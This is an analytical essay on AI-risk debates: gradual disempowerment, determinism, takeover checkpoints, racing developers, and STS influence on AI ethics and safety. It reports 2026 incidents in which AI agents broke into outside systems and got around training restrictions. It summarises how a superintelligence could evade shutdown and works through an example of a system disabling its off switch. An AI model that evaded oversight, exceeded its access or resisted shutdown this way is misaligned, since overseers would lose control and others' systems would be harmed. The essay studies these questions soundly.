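Slow adoption could also cause harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff loses business to one that doesn't. The government then collects more of its taxes from AI companies and less from wages, so it has less reason to listen to voters and more to listen to the companies. Meanwhile, AI produces more of what people read and watch, which affects what they want and whom they blame. These changes reinforce one another.

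The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, which strike suddenly, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it can no longer absorb a shock. Her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, if years of fake videos have taught people to distrust official announcements, a cyberattack that cuts off the electricity could cause a panic, even if the country would once have survived the same attack.

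In Kasirzadeh's account, institutions collapse, while in Kulveit and colleagues' account they may work very efficiently but no longer for people's benefit. Better protection for the power grid would help prevent the collapse but do little about the second outcome.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both accounts. He welcomes their attention to politics and culture, but objects that every feedback they describe makes matters worse. Societies also have feedbacks that counteract change, much as a thermostat switches off the heating when the temperature rises. Jedlička thinks that leaving these out turns people into onlookers.

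In one such response, the author argues that people will act on what they believe AI is doing to them, whether or not they are right, just as customers who believe their bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if its accounts were sound. They may then organise. His examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and would respond differently.

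His historical cases show that people resist, but are weaker evidence that resistance changes the outcome. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and mechanisation continued. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought the farm workers had more success, since many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed them, which is the kind of power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

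A small model can show how much depends on timing. Let x be the share of important decisions that people have handed to AI. If delegation spreads along the S-curve that Modis used, then

dx/dt = r·x(1 − x),

and x eventually reaches 1. Now suppose that resistance reduces r:

r = g − k·x(1 − x),

where g is the pressure to delegate and k is the strength of resistance. The term x(1 − x) is small when people have delegated very little, because few of them mind. It is small again when they have delegated almost everything, because they have little power left to withhold. It is largest, at 1/4, when they have delegated half.

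If k is less than 4g, resistance slows delegation but never stops it. If k = 5g, delegation stops rising at about 28%, and if something pushes it up to 50%, resistance brings it back down. But if it passes 72%, resistance is too weak to stop it, and delegation rises to 100%. Nobody has measured g or k, so we can't use the model to make predictions. But it shows that Jedlička could be right about how people respond at first while Kulveit and colleagues are right about what happens if the response comes too late.

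Jedlička's charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the loss of human influence to the incentives of companies and governments, which is a theory about institutions. They also consider revolt, though he says they assume that AI-assisted security forces would prevent it. His stronger objection is that they treat today's incentives as fixed. A government could change them, for example by taxing the companies that benefit from AI and sharing the money.

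Jedlička also proposes the concept of a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect a "technological singularity". The latter is the supposed point at which AI begins to advance beyond human control. The social singularity could happen first and might prevent the technological one, making the prediction self-defeating. But the revolt might also fail, and a government that suppressed it could end up stronger than before.

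The concept of a social singularity usefully separates what AI does from what people do in expectation of it. But Jedlička says that one occurs only when responses such as protest or regulatory delay become powerful enough to redirect AI. Observers might recognise this only afterwards, and historians have the same difficulty with Hughes's momentum. Jedlička admits that he has no complete predictive model, and that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before any unrest interrupted it.

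### Points where people could intervene

The political scientist Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the broader charge that computer scientists infer social outcomes by extrapolating from technical progress. Some have done this. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within about five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Social scientists can also misjudge a technology's effects. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had.

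Some computer scientists make arguments like Mueller's. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked what it would take for a superintelligent system to exterminate humanity. They say that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming them, or by changing the environment. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system that killed us would lose what keeps it running. It could do without us only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chip-making. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software, and each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to stop.

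Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this out as a formal argument with five checkpoints:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligent system
- giving up control over the resources it needs
- automating the whole economy
- giving the system access to weapons of mass destruction
- shutting it down if it becomes a threat

They think the last four are unreliable. A superintelligence could earn money by trading, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banking that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. Most of this assumes that the system far exceeds people at nearly everything, so a reader who doubts that assumption will find it less convincing. The point about disruption doesn't require superintelligence,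 because people already hesitate to switch off ordinary software that a hospital depends on.

Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but using it requires people to recognise that a system would be dangerous before they build it, and to agree not to build it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory paused. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 shows that a company will sometimes stop part of its work, but no other company stopped with it.

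Having many checkpoints is reassuring only if the reasons for missing them differ. Suppose that people have an even chance of stopping at each of five checkpoints, and that the chances are independent. The probability of missing all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

Now suppose that there is an even chance of a fierce international race. In a race, people stop at each checkpoint with probability 0.1, and otherwise with probability 0.9. The average chance of stopping is still 0.5, but the probability of missing all five is

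0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%.

Richards and colleagues show that people would have several opportunities to intervene. They say much less about whether the same pressure could make people miss all of them.

### Systems that act on their own

The strongest reason to think AI breaks the pattern is that the artefacts STS scholars studied didn't make plans. One STS approach, actor-network theory, which Akrich helped develop with Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, does treat objects as actors. It counts a speed bump that slows drivers as an actor, much like the police officer it replaces. But if drivers find a way around the speed bump, it stays where it is. An AI agent with an objective can try another way to pursue it when somebody blocks the first, so a safeguard that works at first may later fail.

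In 2026, AI agents took a number of actions that nobody had authorised, including breaking into the computer systems of outside organisations. The STS answer is that people at companies decided to train the agents, connect them to tools and networks, and supervise them as closely or loosely as they did. This is right about responsibility. It also helps separate two meanings of autonomy. An agent that acts without permission is an autonomous machine, whereas the claim that technology is autonomous is about how technology develops. A machine can escape supervision even if people could easily have decided not to build it.

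But people can choose to start something that they can't later control. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria, chose to release about two dozen rabbits so that he could hunt them. Within about fifty years, rabbits had spread across much of the continent, and a fence over a thousand miles long failed to keep them out of the west. In the 1950s scientists released a virus that killed most of them, but the survivors' descendants became resistant. Knowing that the spread began with Austin's decision would have done little to help a farmer in 1900.

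People can currently stop AI agents, because the agents run on computers that have owners and need electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI. For that to happen, employers will have to keep paying for supervision even when a competitor saves money by doing without it. They will also have to remain able to work without the agents. A bank that had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work could still switch its agents off, but it would have a strong reason not to, because none of its remaining staff could take over.

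## Do people who warn of AI catastrophe think AI is inevitable?

Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe believe that humanity can still prevent it, and some of them want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Others expect somebody to build it eventually, and hope to influence when and how carefully it is built. Critics are right to call this expectation a soft form of determinism, but several of them also apply the label to people who are asking for a halt, and it describes those people poorly.

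### What critics found in the texts

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared how three camps write about AI. They used discourse analysis, a close reading of the assumptions behind a text's language, and picked one manifesto-like text from each camp:

- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, for people who fear extinction
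- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, for "accelerationists", who want developers to go as fast as possible
- the research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, for scholars who study the harm AI does now

They asked what future each text describes, whom it treats as winners and losers, what role it gives science and technology, and whether it leaves people any room to change AI's course.

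Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three camps. They conclude that each regards the future as predetermined if nobody adopts its remedy. MIRI treats human extinction or loss of power as virtually certain unless governments halt or slow the development of superintelligence. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory, but sees free markets and more technology as the only way to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities resist and researchers reorganise their work.

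That test is so broad that almost anyone who warns of a danger and proposes a remedy would count as a determinist. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation, for example, isn't a fatalist, because the prediction depends on what the surgeon does. DAIR's supposed determinism is also the reverse of technological determinism, since DAIR expects social power to decide what becomes of AI. A narrower criticism is stronger. MIRI presents a global "off switch" as the only way out, and readers who accept that framing may overlook other remedies. Three texts can't show how common this is, and people write manifestos to win support, not to list every option. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves describe their study as a snapshot.

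*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) used a much larger sample. The researchers searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries on AI and existential risk, and narrowed these down to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips and politics. The papers presented the steady growth of capabilities as a given, which Bareis and colleagues call a technological determinist worldview. One paper, by Leonard Dung, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

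This is the critics' best evidence, but a paper can leave something out without denying it. A paper on how a badly trained system might behave can take the system's existence as its starting point. Wyatt would call that methodological determinism. Some modellers state the assumption openly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama model self-improving AI and assume "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. The restriction to peer-reviewed papers also excludes Carlsmith's report and the *AI 2027* scenario, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that reports, books and blogs dominate this debate.

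In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp describe how people can come to treat an uncertain prediction as settled. Their position paper comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. In their account, someone first says that AGI will exist with some probability. People then stop mentioning the probability and make every other policy fit around AGI, even though whether to build it should have been one of the policy questions.

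Their quotations support this only in part. They cite Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but this is a claim that AGI is feasible, not that it is inevitable. They also cite the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that current trends "must effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. This is closer to a claim of inevitability, because it treats continued growth as the default and a stop as what needs explaining.

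In a footnote, Müller and Spielkamp also give Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, as an example of pessimistic determinism. But the 2023 article they cite is titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a demand that makes sense only if he thinks people can stop AI development.

Spending may be better evidence of what people believe than quotations are. Müller and Spielkamp point out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This research helps people live with advanced AI but does not help them decide whether to have it. Still, a funder might choose alignment because it thinks a halt is unlikely rather than impossible, and the figure means little without knowing how much Open Philanthropy spent on regulation.

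### Belief or preference?

A researcher who never proposes stopping AI may think people can't stop it, or may not want them to. Hecker's (2018) Cambridge doctoral thesis in politics, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, traces how this belief and this preference become mixed in Bostrom's work and the field that grew from it.

In this argument, a supervolcano, an asteroid or the death of the sun would sooner or later wipe out humanity, and only advanced technology could prevent it. New technology is also the greatest danger for the foreseeable future. But renouncing it for good would itself be an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. Hecker sums up this position as "progress or perish" and argues that it reduces politics and ethics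 to the management of technology.

This reasoning implies that people ought to keep developing technology, not that technology develops by itself. Someone could accept that value judgement while believing that governments could ban all research tomorrow.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, suspect that this value judgement explains much of the field's determinism. Both existential risk researchers, they criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they associate with Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord. They noticed that researchers in the field are often willing to stop dangerous biology, such as experiments that give viruses new abilities, but are reluctant to stop AI. One possible explanation is that biology is easier to control, though Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument for this. Another is that AI is central to the future these researchers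 hope for and virus experiments are not, which would make the determinism "prescriptive, not descriptive". In a later version of the paper, they say it is unclear which explanation is right.

The comparison is clever because it covers the same researchers' attitudes to two technologies. But a company can earn billions from a better AI model and very little from a more dangerous virus, so even a researcher with no utopian hopes could expect a ban on virus experiments to work better than a ban on AI development.

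Hopes for the far future also poorly explain reluctance to delay. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who accepts this calculation should be willing to wait fifty years for safer AI. People who hope to enjoy the benefits themselves have more reason to hurry, as do people who think a delay would fail. The comparison with biology can't show which of these motives explains the reluctance.

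Cremer and Kemp point out that many people in the field fear "lock-in", a state in which humanity loses its ability to choose a different future. They argue that if the world has no choice but to develop dangerous technologies, it is already locked in.

### What people hold fixed

People who warn of catastrophe disagree about which parts of the future are still open. The table sets out four common positions.

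| Position | What it treats as fixed | What it treats as open | What its supporters recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential development | People will eventually obtain every important capability | The order and timing | Speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones |
| A halt | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone | Whether anybody builds it | Ban it worldwide and enforce the ban |
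| A conditional ban | Very little | Whether and when to build it, and who decides | Keep the ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Careful competition | Rivals will build it | Who leads, and how careful the leader is | Stay near the front and invest in safety |

The Mechanize essay, which leaves open little more than the date, doesn't belong in the table because its authors welcome what they predict.

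Bostrom has long held that technological development has a fixed destination, while strongly emphasizing human choice. Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Existential Risks* that how people deal with new technologies may well decide whether humanity has a future. Yet under his completion conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability as long as research continues. Hecker sees this as a blend of two traditions that Langdon Winner described, one in which people freely choose their tools and one in which technology develops beyond their control. It reminds Hecker of Marxism, whose followers hoped to change the world while still obeying the laws of history.

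Differential technological development connects the two ideas. Yudkowsky gave an early example in 2008, when he argued that friendly superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help control nanotechnology but not the other way round. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs, Dafoe and colleagues turn the idea into a principle for governments and funders. They point to low-emission energy, which governments promoted as a substitute for more harmful sources. They conclude that people can sometimes foresee the effects of technologies and can sometimes change their relative timing.

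A small calculation shows why the order could matter even if nobody can prevent either technology. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives g years before the defence against it, and that catastrophe strikes at a constant rate h during the gap. Then

P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−hg).

With h = 0.02 a year and a gap of 20 years, the risk is 33%. Delaying the dangerous technology by ten years cuts the risk to 18%, and if the defence comes first, the risk disappears. But delaying both technologies by ten years leaves the gap at 20 years and the risk at 33%. A general slowdown therefore helps only if it gives the defence time to catch up. People who want to pause AI usually think a pause would do this, because safety researchers could keep working while the largest training runs stopped.

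*Democratising Risk* raises two objections to differential development, the policy of slowing some technologies while speeding up others. The first is that nobody can reliably tell decades in advance which uninvented technologies will be dangerous. The second is that carrying out the policy worldwide seems to require more control than simply banning the worst technologies. This second objection is strong against anyone who rejects bans as impractical but recommends differential development. It is weaker where a government only needs to subsidise a protective technology, as many did with solar power. Differential development is also difficult in AI because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so the same research can advance both the danger and the defence.

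### Calls for a halt

Yudkowsky has since moved from arguing about the order of technologies to asking governments to stop superintelligence. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The title is a very hard shaping claim, since it implies that no society could survive superintelligence through better institutions. But the word "if" is incompatible with a hard autonomy claim. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to prevent anybody from building it, and in his 2023 article Yudkowsky said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He would not be a determinist about how technology develops even if he were wrong about the danger or thought that governments would probably refuse.

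The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. A person could sign it without believing that superintelligence is near or that it would kill everyone. The demand for public support also partly answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint that a small elite decides which risks humanity should take. Their comparison between biology and AI predates these campaigns and no longer describes a field in which prominent members want to ban the most advanced AI.

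### "A rival would build it anyway"

Some people who warn of catastrophe are building the technology themselves. In the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, Anthropic calls this a calculated bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", developers who care about safety should be at the front. The company acts as though powerful AI is coming regardless, although the constitution states this only as a condition.

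In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Whether this reasoning is sound depends on what the competitor wants. Suppose that each of two developers values a world where both stop at 3 and a world where both build at 1. Stopping while the other builds is worth 0, and building while the other stops is worth 2. A developer who thinks that the other will stop with probability p expects

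3p from stopping, and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from building.

It should stop if p is above one half. If each expects the other to build, both will build, and each can truthfully say that its rival would have done so anyway. But the outcome is inevitable only because they expect it. If they had trusted each other to stop, both would have stopped and been better off.

Now suppose that building alone is worth 4, because the winner takes the whole market. Building is then worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from holding back. Trust no longer helps, and only an outside authority or a change in the rewards could stop the developers. A developer that cites its rivals as a reason to build is therefore making a claim about their preferences, and would need evidence that they wouldn't accept a joint halt.

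### What developers and governments did in 2026

Developers did stop some work in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

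On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

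Later that month an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

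These decisions are good evidence that competition leaves a developer some room to slow down, because OpenAI gave up time and a product launch while its rivals were close behind. They are much weaker evidence that people could avoid the technology altogether, because OpenAI paused after trouble with its own systems and planned to resume once it had better safeguards. The executives' statements fit the version of the game in which each developer would slow down if the others did, but a developer that hoped to race ahead alone would have reason to make the same statements. The commitment that Amodei and Altman made individually, to admit evaluators, also takes far less time than a halt.

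The US government declined to impose a slower pace. Donald Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported a few days later that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Anyone who predicted that Washington wouldn't stop the developers has been right so far, but this was a president's decision, and he or a successor could change it. In the same week, the United States and China agreed to measures short of a slowdown, including a channel for AI incidents and further talks.

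### When the two beliefs fit together

Somebody who says that superintelligence is coming, and then that society can decide how it turns out, may seem to change sides halfway through. The two beliefs are consistent if they are about different events. Let D be the arrival of a dangerous capability and C a catastrophe. For two courses of action, a and b, it is possible that

P(D | a) = P(D | b) = 1, while P(C | a) ≠ P(C | b).

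A coastal town can't prevent a storm, for example, but it can strengthen its sea wall.

The combination stops making sense when people use a claim about the long run to dismiss a proposal for the near future. Even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence by 2100, governments might still delay it until 2050, and more than twenty years of preparation could be worth a great deal. It also misleads when the speaker helps decide whether AI gets built. An AI executive who says that AI is coming is partly announcing the company's plans, unlike a meteorologist predicting a storm.

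Competition creates a harder problem, because the pressure that makes a halt seem hopeless may also make careful development hopeless. If rivals would overtake a company that stopped, they might also overtake one that spent months on extra safety testing. One answer is that a company that spends a tenth of its budget on safety may fall only slightly behind, while one that stops for good drops out of the race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where every team builds AI and chooses only how careful to be, a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead without being overtaken.

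This answer works for a developer well ahead of its rivals but not for one level with them. Anthropic's revised policy also makes a pause depend on a significant lead. The policy is consistent with the company's view of competition, but it offers the least protection in a close race, when the model predicts developers will take the greatest risks. A ban covering every developer wouldn't depend on anyone's lead, but governments would have to enforce it.

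## How much did AI ethics and AI safety draw on science and technology studies?

AI ethics drew a good deal on STS, while AI safety drew on it rather little. This is fairly clear from the texts each field relies on and from researchers' accounts of where their ideas came from. The size of the difference is much harder to establish, because the two large bibliometric studies of the fields measured how much the fields collaborate and engage with each other, and neither counted references to STS.

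### Early work on AI and bias

In the 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed people at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, as they tried to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system was designed on the assumption that each user was carrying out a plan, and it used the buttons they pressed to estimate which step they had reached. Users who had misunderstood an instruction still pressed buttons, so the system often carried on without detecting the mistake. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman argued that people treat a plan as a rough guide and work out what to do as they go along. Many AI researchers of the time thought of intelligent action as carrying out a plan.

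Philip Agre, who trained as an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar view from inside the field. He found it hard to describe an alternative because his colleagues took an idea seriously only once somebody could build it. In a 1997 essay he called for a "critical technical practice", in which researchers keep building systems but also examine the assumptions in their vocabulary.

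Unlike these two works, *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) was mainly about unfair treatment. In it, Batya Friedman, who studies the design of information systems, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguished bias that already exists in society, bias that comes from technical decisions, and bias that emerges later, when people use a system in circumstances its designers didn't expect. One of their examples was an airline reservation system that listed its owner's flights first. Their work owed at least as much to philosophy and computing as to STS, so AI ethics had more than one source from the beginning.

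### The five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, made the most explicit attempt to bring STS into research on fair machine learning. The team included a lawyer, two computer scientists and Janet Vertesi, a sociologist of science and technology. They named Suchman, Agre, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe and the sociologist Harry Collins as forerunners, but did not cite Friedman and Nissenbaum.

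"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" criticizes abstraction, the habit of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. It argues that fairness is a property of a court or an employer, so a program can't be fair by itself. Its main example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The table lists the five mistakes the paper warns against.

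| Trap | The mistake | In the courtroom | What STS offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome | Judges decide whom to detain, and they often depart from the score | John Law's "heterogeneous engineering", which plans for people and machines together |
| Portability | Reusing a tool in a setting it doesn't suit | A tool that works in one court district may be unfair in the next | Madeleine Akrich's "scripts", the assumptions a design makes about its users |
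| Formalism | Taking a mathematical definition for the whole meaning of fairness | A score can satisfy one definition and violate another | SCOT |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Judges may start to value predicted danger above rehabilitation | Studies of how groups use new tools to gain power, and SCOT again |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be a technology | Releasing people charged with non-violent offences might make the score unnecessary | Asking first whether to build anything |

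To illustrate the framing trap, suppose that a score flags 30% of defendants in each of two groups as high-risk. If a judge detains every flagged defendant in one group but only half of those in the other, the detention rates are 30% and 15%. The court then treats the groups unequally even though the score flags them at the same rate.

For the formalism trap, Selbst and colleagues point to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The news organisation ProPublica objected that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that it was equally accurate for both. Both can be right. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then the share of harmless people whom the score wrongly flags is

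f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a score flags reoffend, and the score fails to flag 30% of those who reoffend. If half of the first group reoffend, the score wrongly flags 47% of those who don't. If 30% of the second group reoffend, it wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. A designer can't equalize the rates of wrongful flags without making one of the other two rates unequal, and can't determine mathematically which equality matters most.

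Selbst and colleagues use the social construction of technology (SCOT) to describe fairness as in a period of interpretive flexibility, in which different groups want different things from a "fair" system. Researchers want precise definitions and portable code, while companies that sell risk scores want a settled standard. The people being scored usually have little say. Computer scientists might then become "accidental kingmakers" because they solve the problems of the groups that happen to know them.

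Designers risk reaching closure too early if they agree that a system is fair once it contains a mathematical model of fairness. They would then have turned the problem into one that a computer can solve and declared it finished. The paper therefore advises researchers to keep the question of fairness open until the technology addresses more groups' concerns.

The discussion of the ripple effect uses SCOT's terms again. New groups can reinterpret a tool that others thought was settled. For example, a newly elected government can use a score to detain people when it was meant to keep them out of jail. In the discussion of solutionism, researchers are a relevant social group that may conclude it should withdraw.

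This paper's version of SCOT pays more attention to power than the original did. Citing studies of the Model T Ford, the electric refrigerator and the Betamax, the paper claims that winning technologies won because powerful companies had an interest in them, not because they were technically better. Pinch and Bijker's bicycle study made no such claim, and the air tyre's success on the racetrack would fit it poorly. But the change partly answers Langdon Winner's complaint that constructivists overlook power.

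Selbst and colleagues also reject the autonomy claim, calling the idea that "technology advances of its own accord" a "misconception". But they don't reject the shaping claim. The ripple effect trap is about what a technology does to the people and institutions that adopt it, which would be no reason for worry if technology had no effects of its own.

### How deep the influence went

Even a widely cited paper can't show what a whole field believes. Selbst and colleagues complained that almost all papers on fair machine learning looked only at the model, its inputs and its outputs. They also explained basic STS ideas, which suggests they didn't expect most readers to know them.

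Later evidence also suggests that the influence was uneven. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists, found that ethical practices built on automation and measurement had gained some legitimacy, while those based on people's lived experience had not. The study builds on Suchman and Forsythe, so STS was still influencing AI ethics in 2024. But a company could adopt a fairness metric from AI ethics without adopting any ideas from STS.

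### Where AI safety's ideas came from

The concerns behind AI safety are older than the term. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might lose control of increasingly capable machines. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces the field to worries about a technological singularity and to the growing use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. It names the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom as prominent supporters. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) adds that AI safety researchers commonly forecast what AI will be able to do, often over long periods.

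Analytic philosophy supplied much of the moral argument for AI safety. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue for giving priority to existential risk.

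Decision theory supplied a model of the machine. In the standard version, an agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where o runs over the possible outcomes and U measures how much the agent values each one. Suppose that a system assigns 1 to finishing its task and 0 to anything else, and that there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9. If the system can disable the switch at no cost, doing so has an expected utility of 1. This is instrumental convergence in its simplest form. The calculation contains nothing about who built the system, who paid for it or what the users wanted, which are the facts an STS scholar would normally start with.

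Computer scientists turned such worries into research problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and five colleagues, set out five, including systems that cause harmful side effects, exploit loopholes in how their designers score them, or fail when conditions change. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat that paper as the point where philosophers' concerns became a technical agenda. They also attribute a strong role to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They list critical theory, STS and applied ethics as sources for AI ethics. These claims come from their background sketch of the two fields, not from their data.

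The closest study of the people involved is by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The term "epistemic culture" comes from STS. Karin Knorr Cetina used it for the different ways in which particle physicists and molecular biologists decide that they know something. Ahmed and colleagues applied it to four kinds of activity through which people in AI safety form a community and spread its ideas:

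- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed the community in its own settings. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) and the study of existential risk were foundational to AI safety.

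On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the research began in 2022. Many of the people the team studied had backgrounds in computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had backgrounds in philosophy or physics. She mentioned no sociologists or historians. The people in the study had read many of the same books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's work on effective altruism and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities.

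This is good evidence about the community the team studied, but their search may have missed people who came to AI safety from computer security or safety engineering. Ahmed said they started with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, gave money to related causes. A search that starts there will find effective altruists. The team also deliberately left out AI ethics, so the study can't be used to compare the two fields.

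### Measuring the gap between the fields

Roytburg and Miller measured who co-authors papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, from 2020 to 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. Their co-author network includes the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of the papers.

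Their main finding is that 83.1% of co-authorship links stay within one community. If the communities were equally large and people chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about 50%, so the separation is substantial.

The figure leaves something out, though. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. For each link between the communities, that means about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics. The overall share is then

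(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%,

which matches their result exactly. So the calculation seems to recognise only two kinds of author. Yet 51% of the people in the network had matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each of them to a side, and these are the people most likely to connect the communities.

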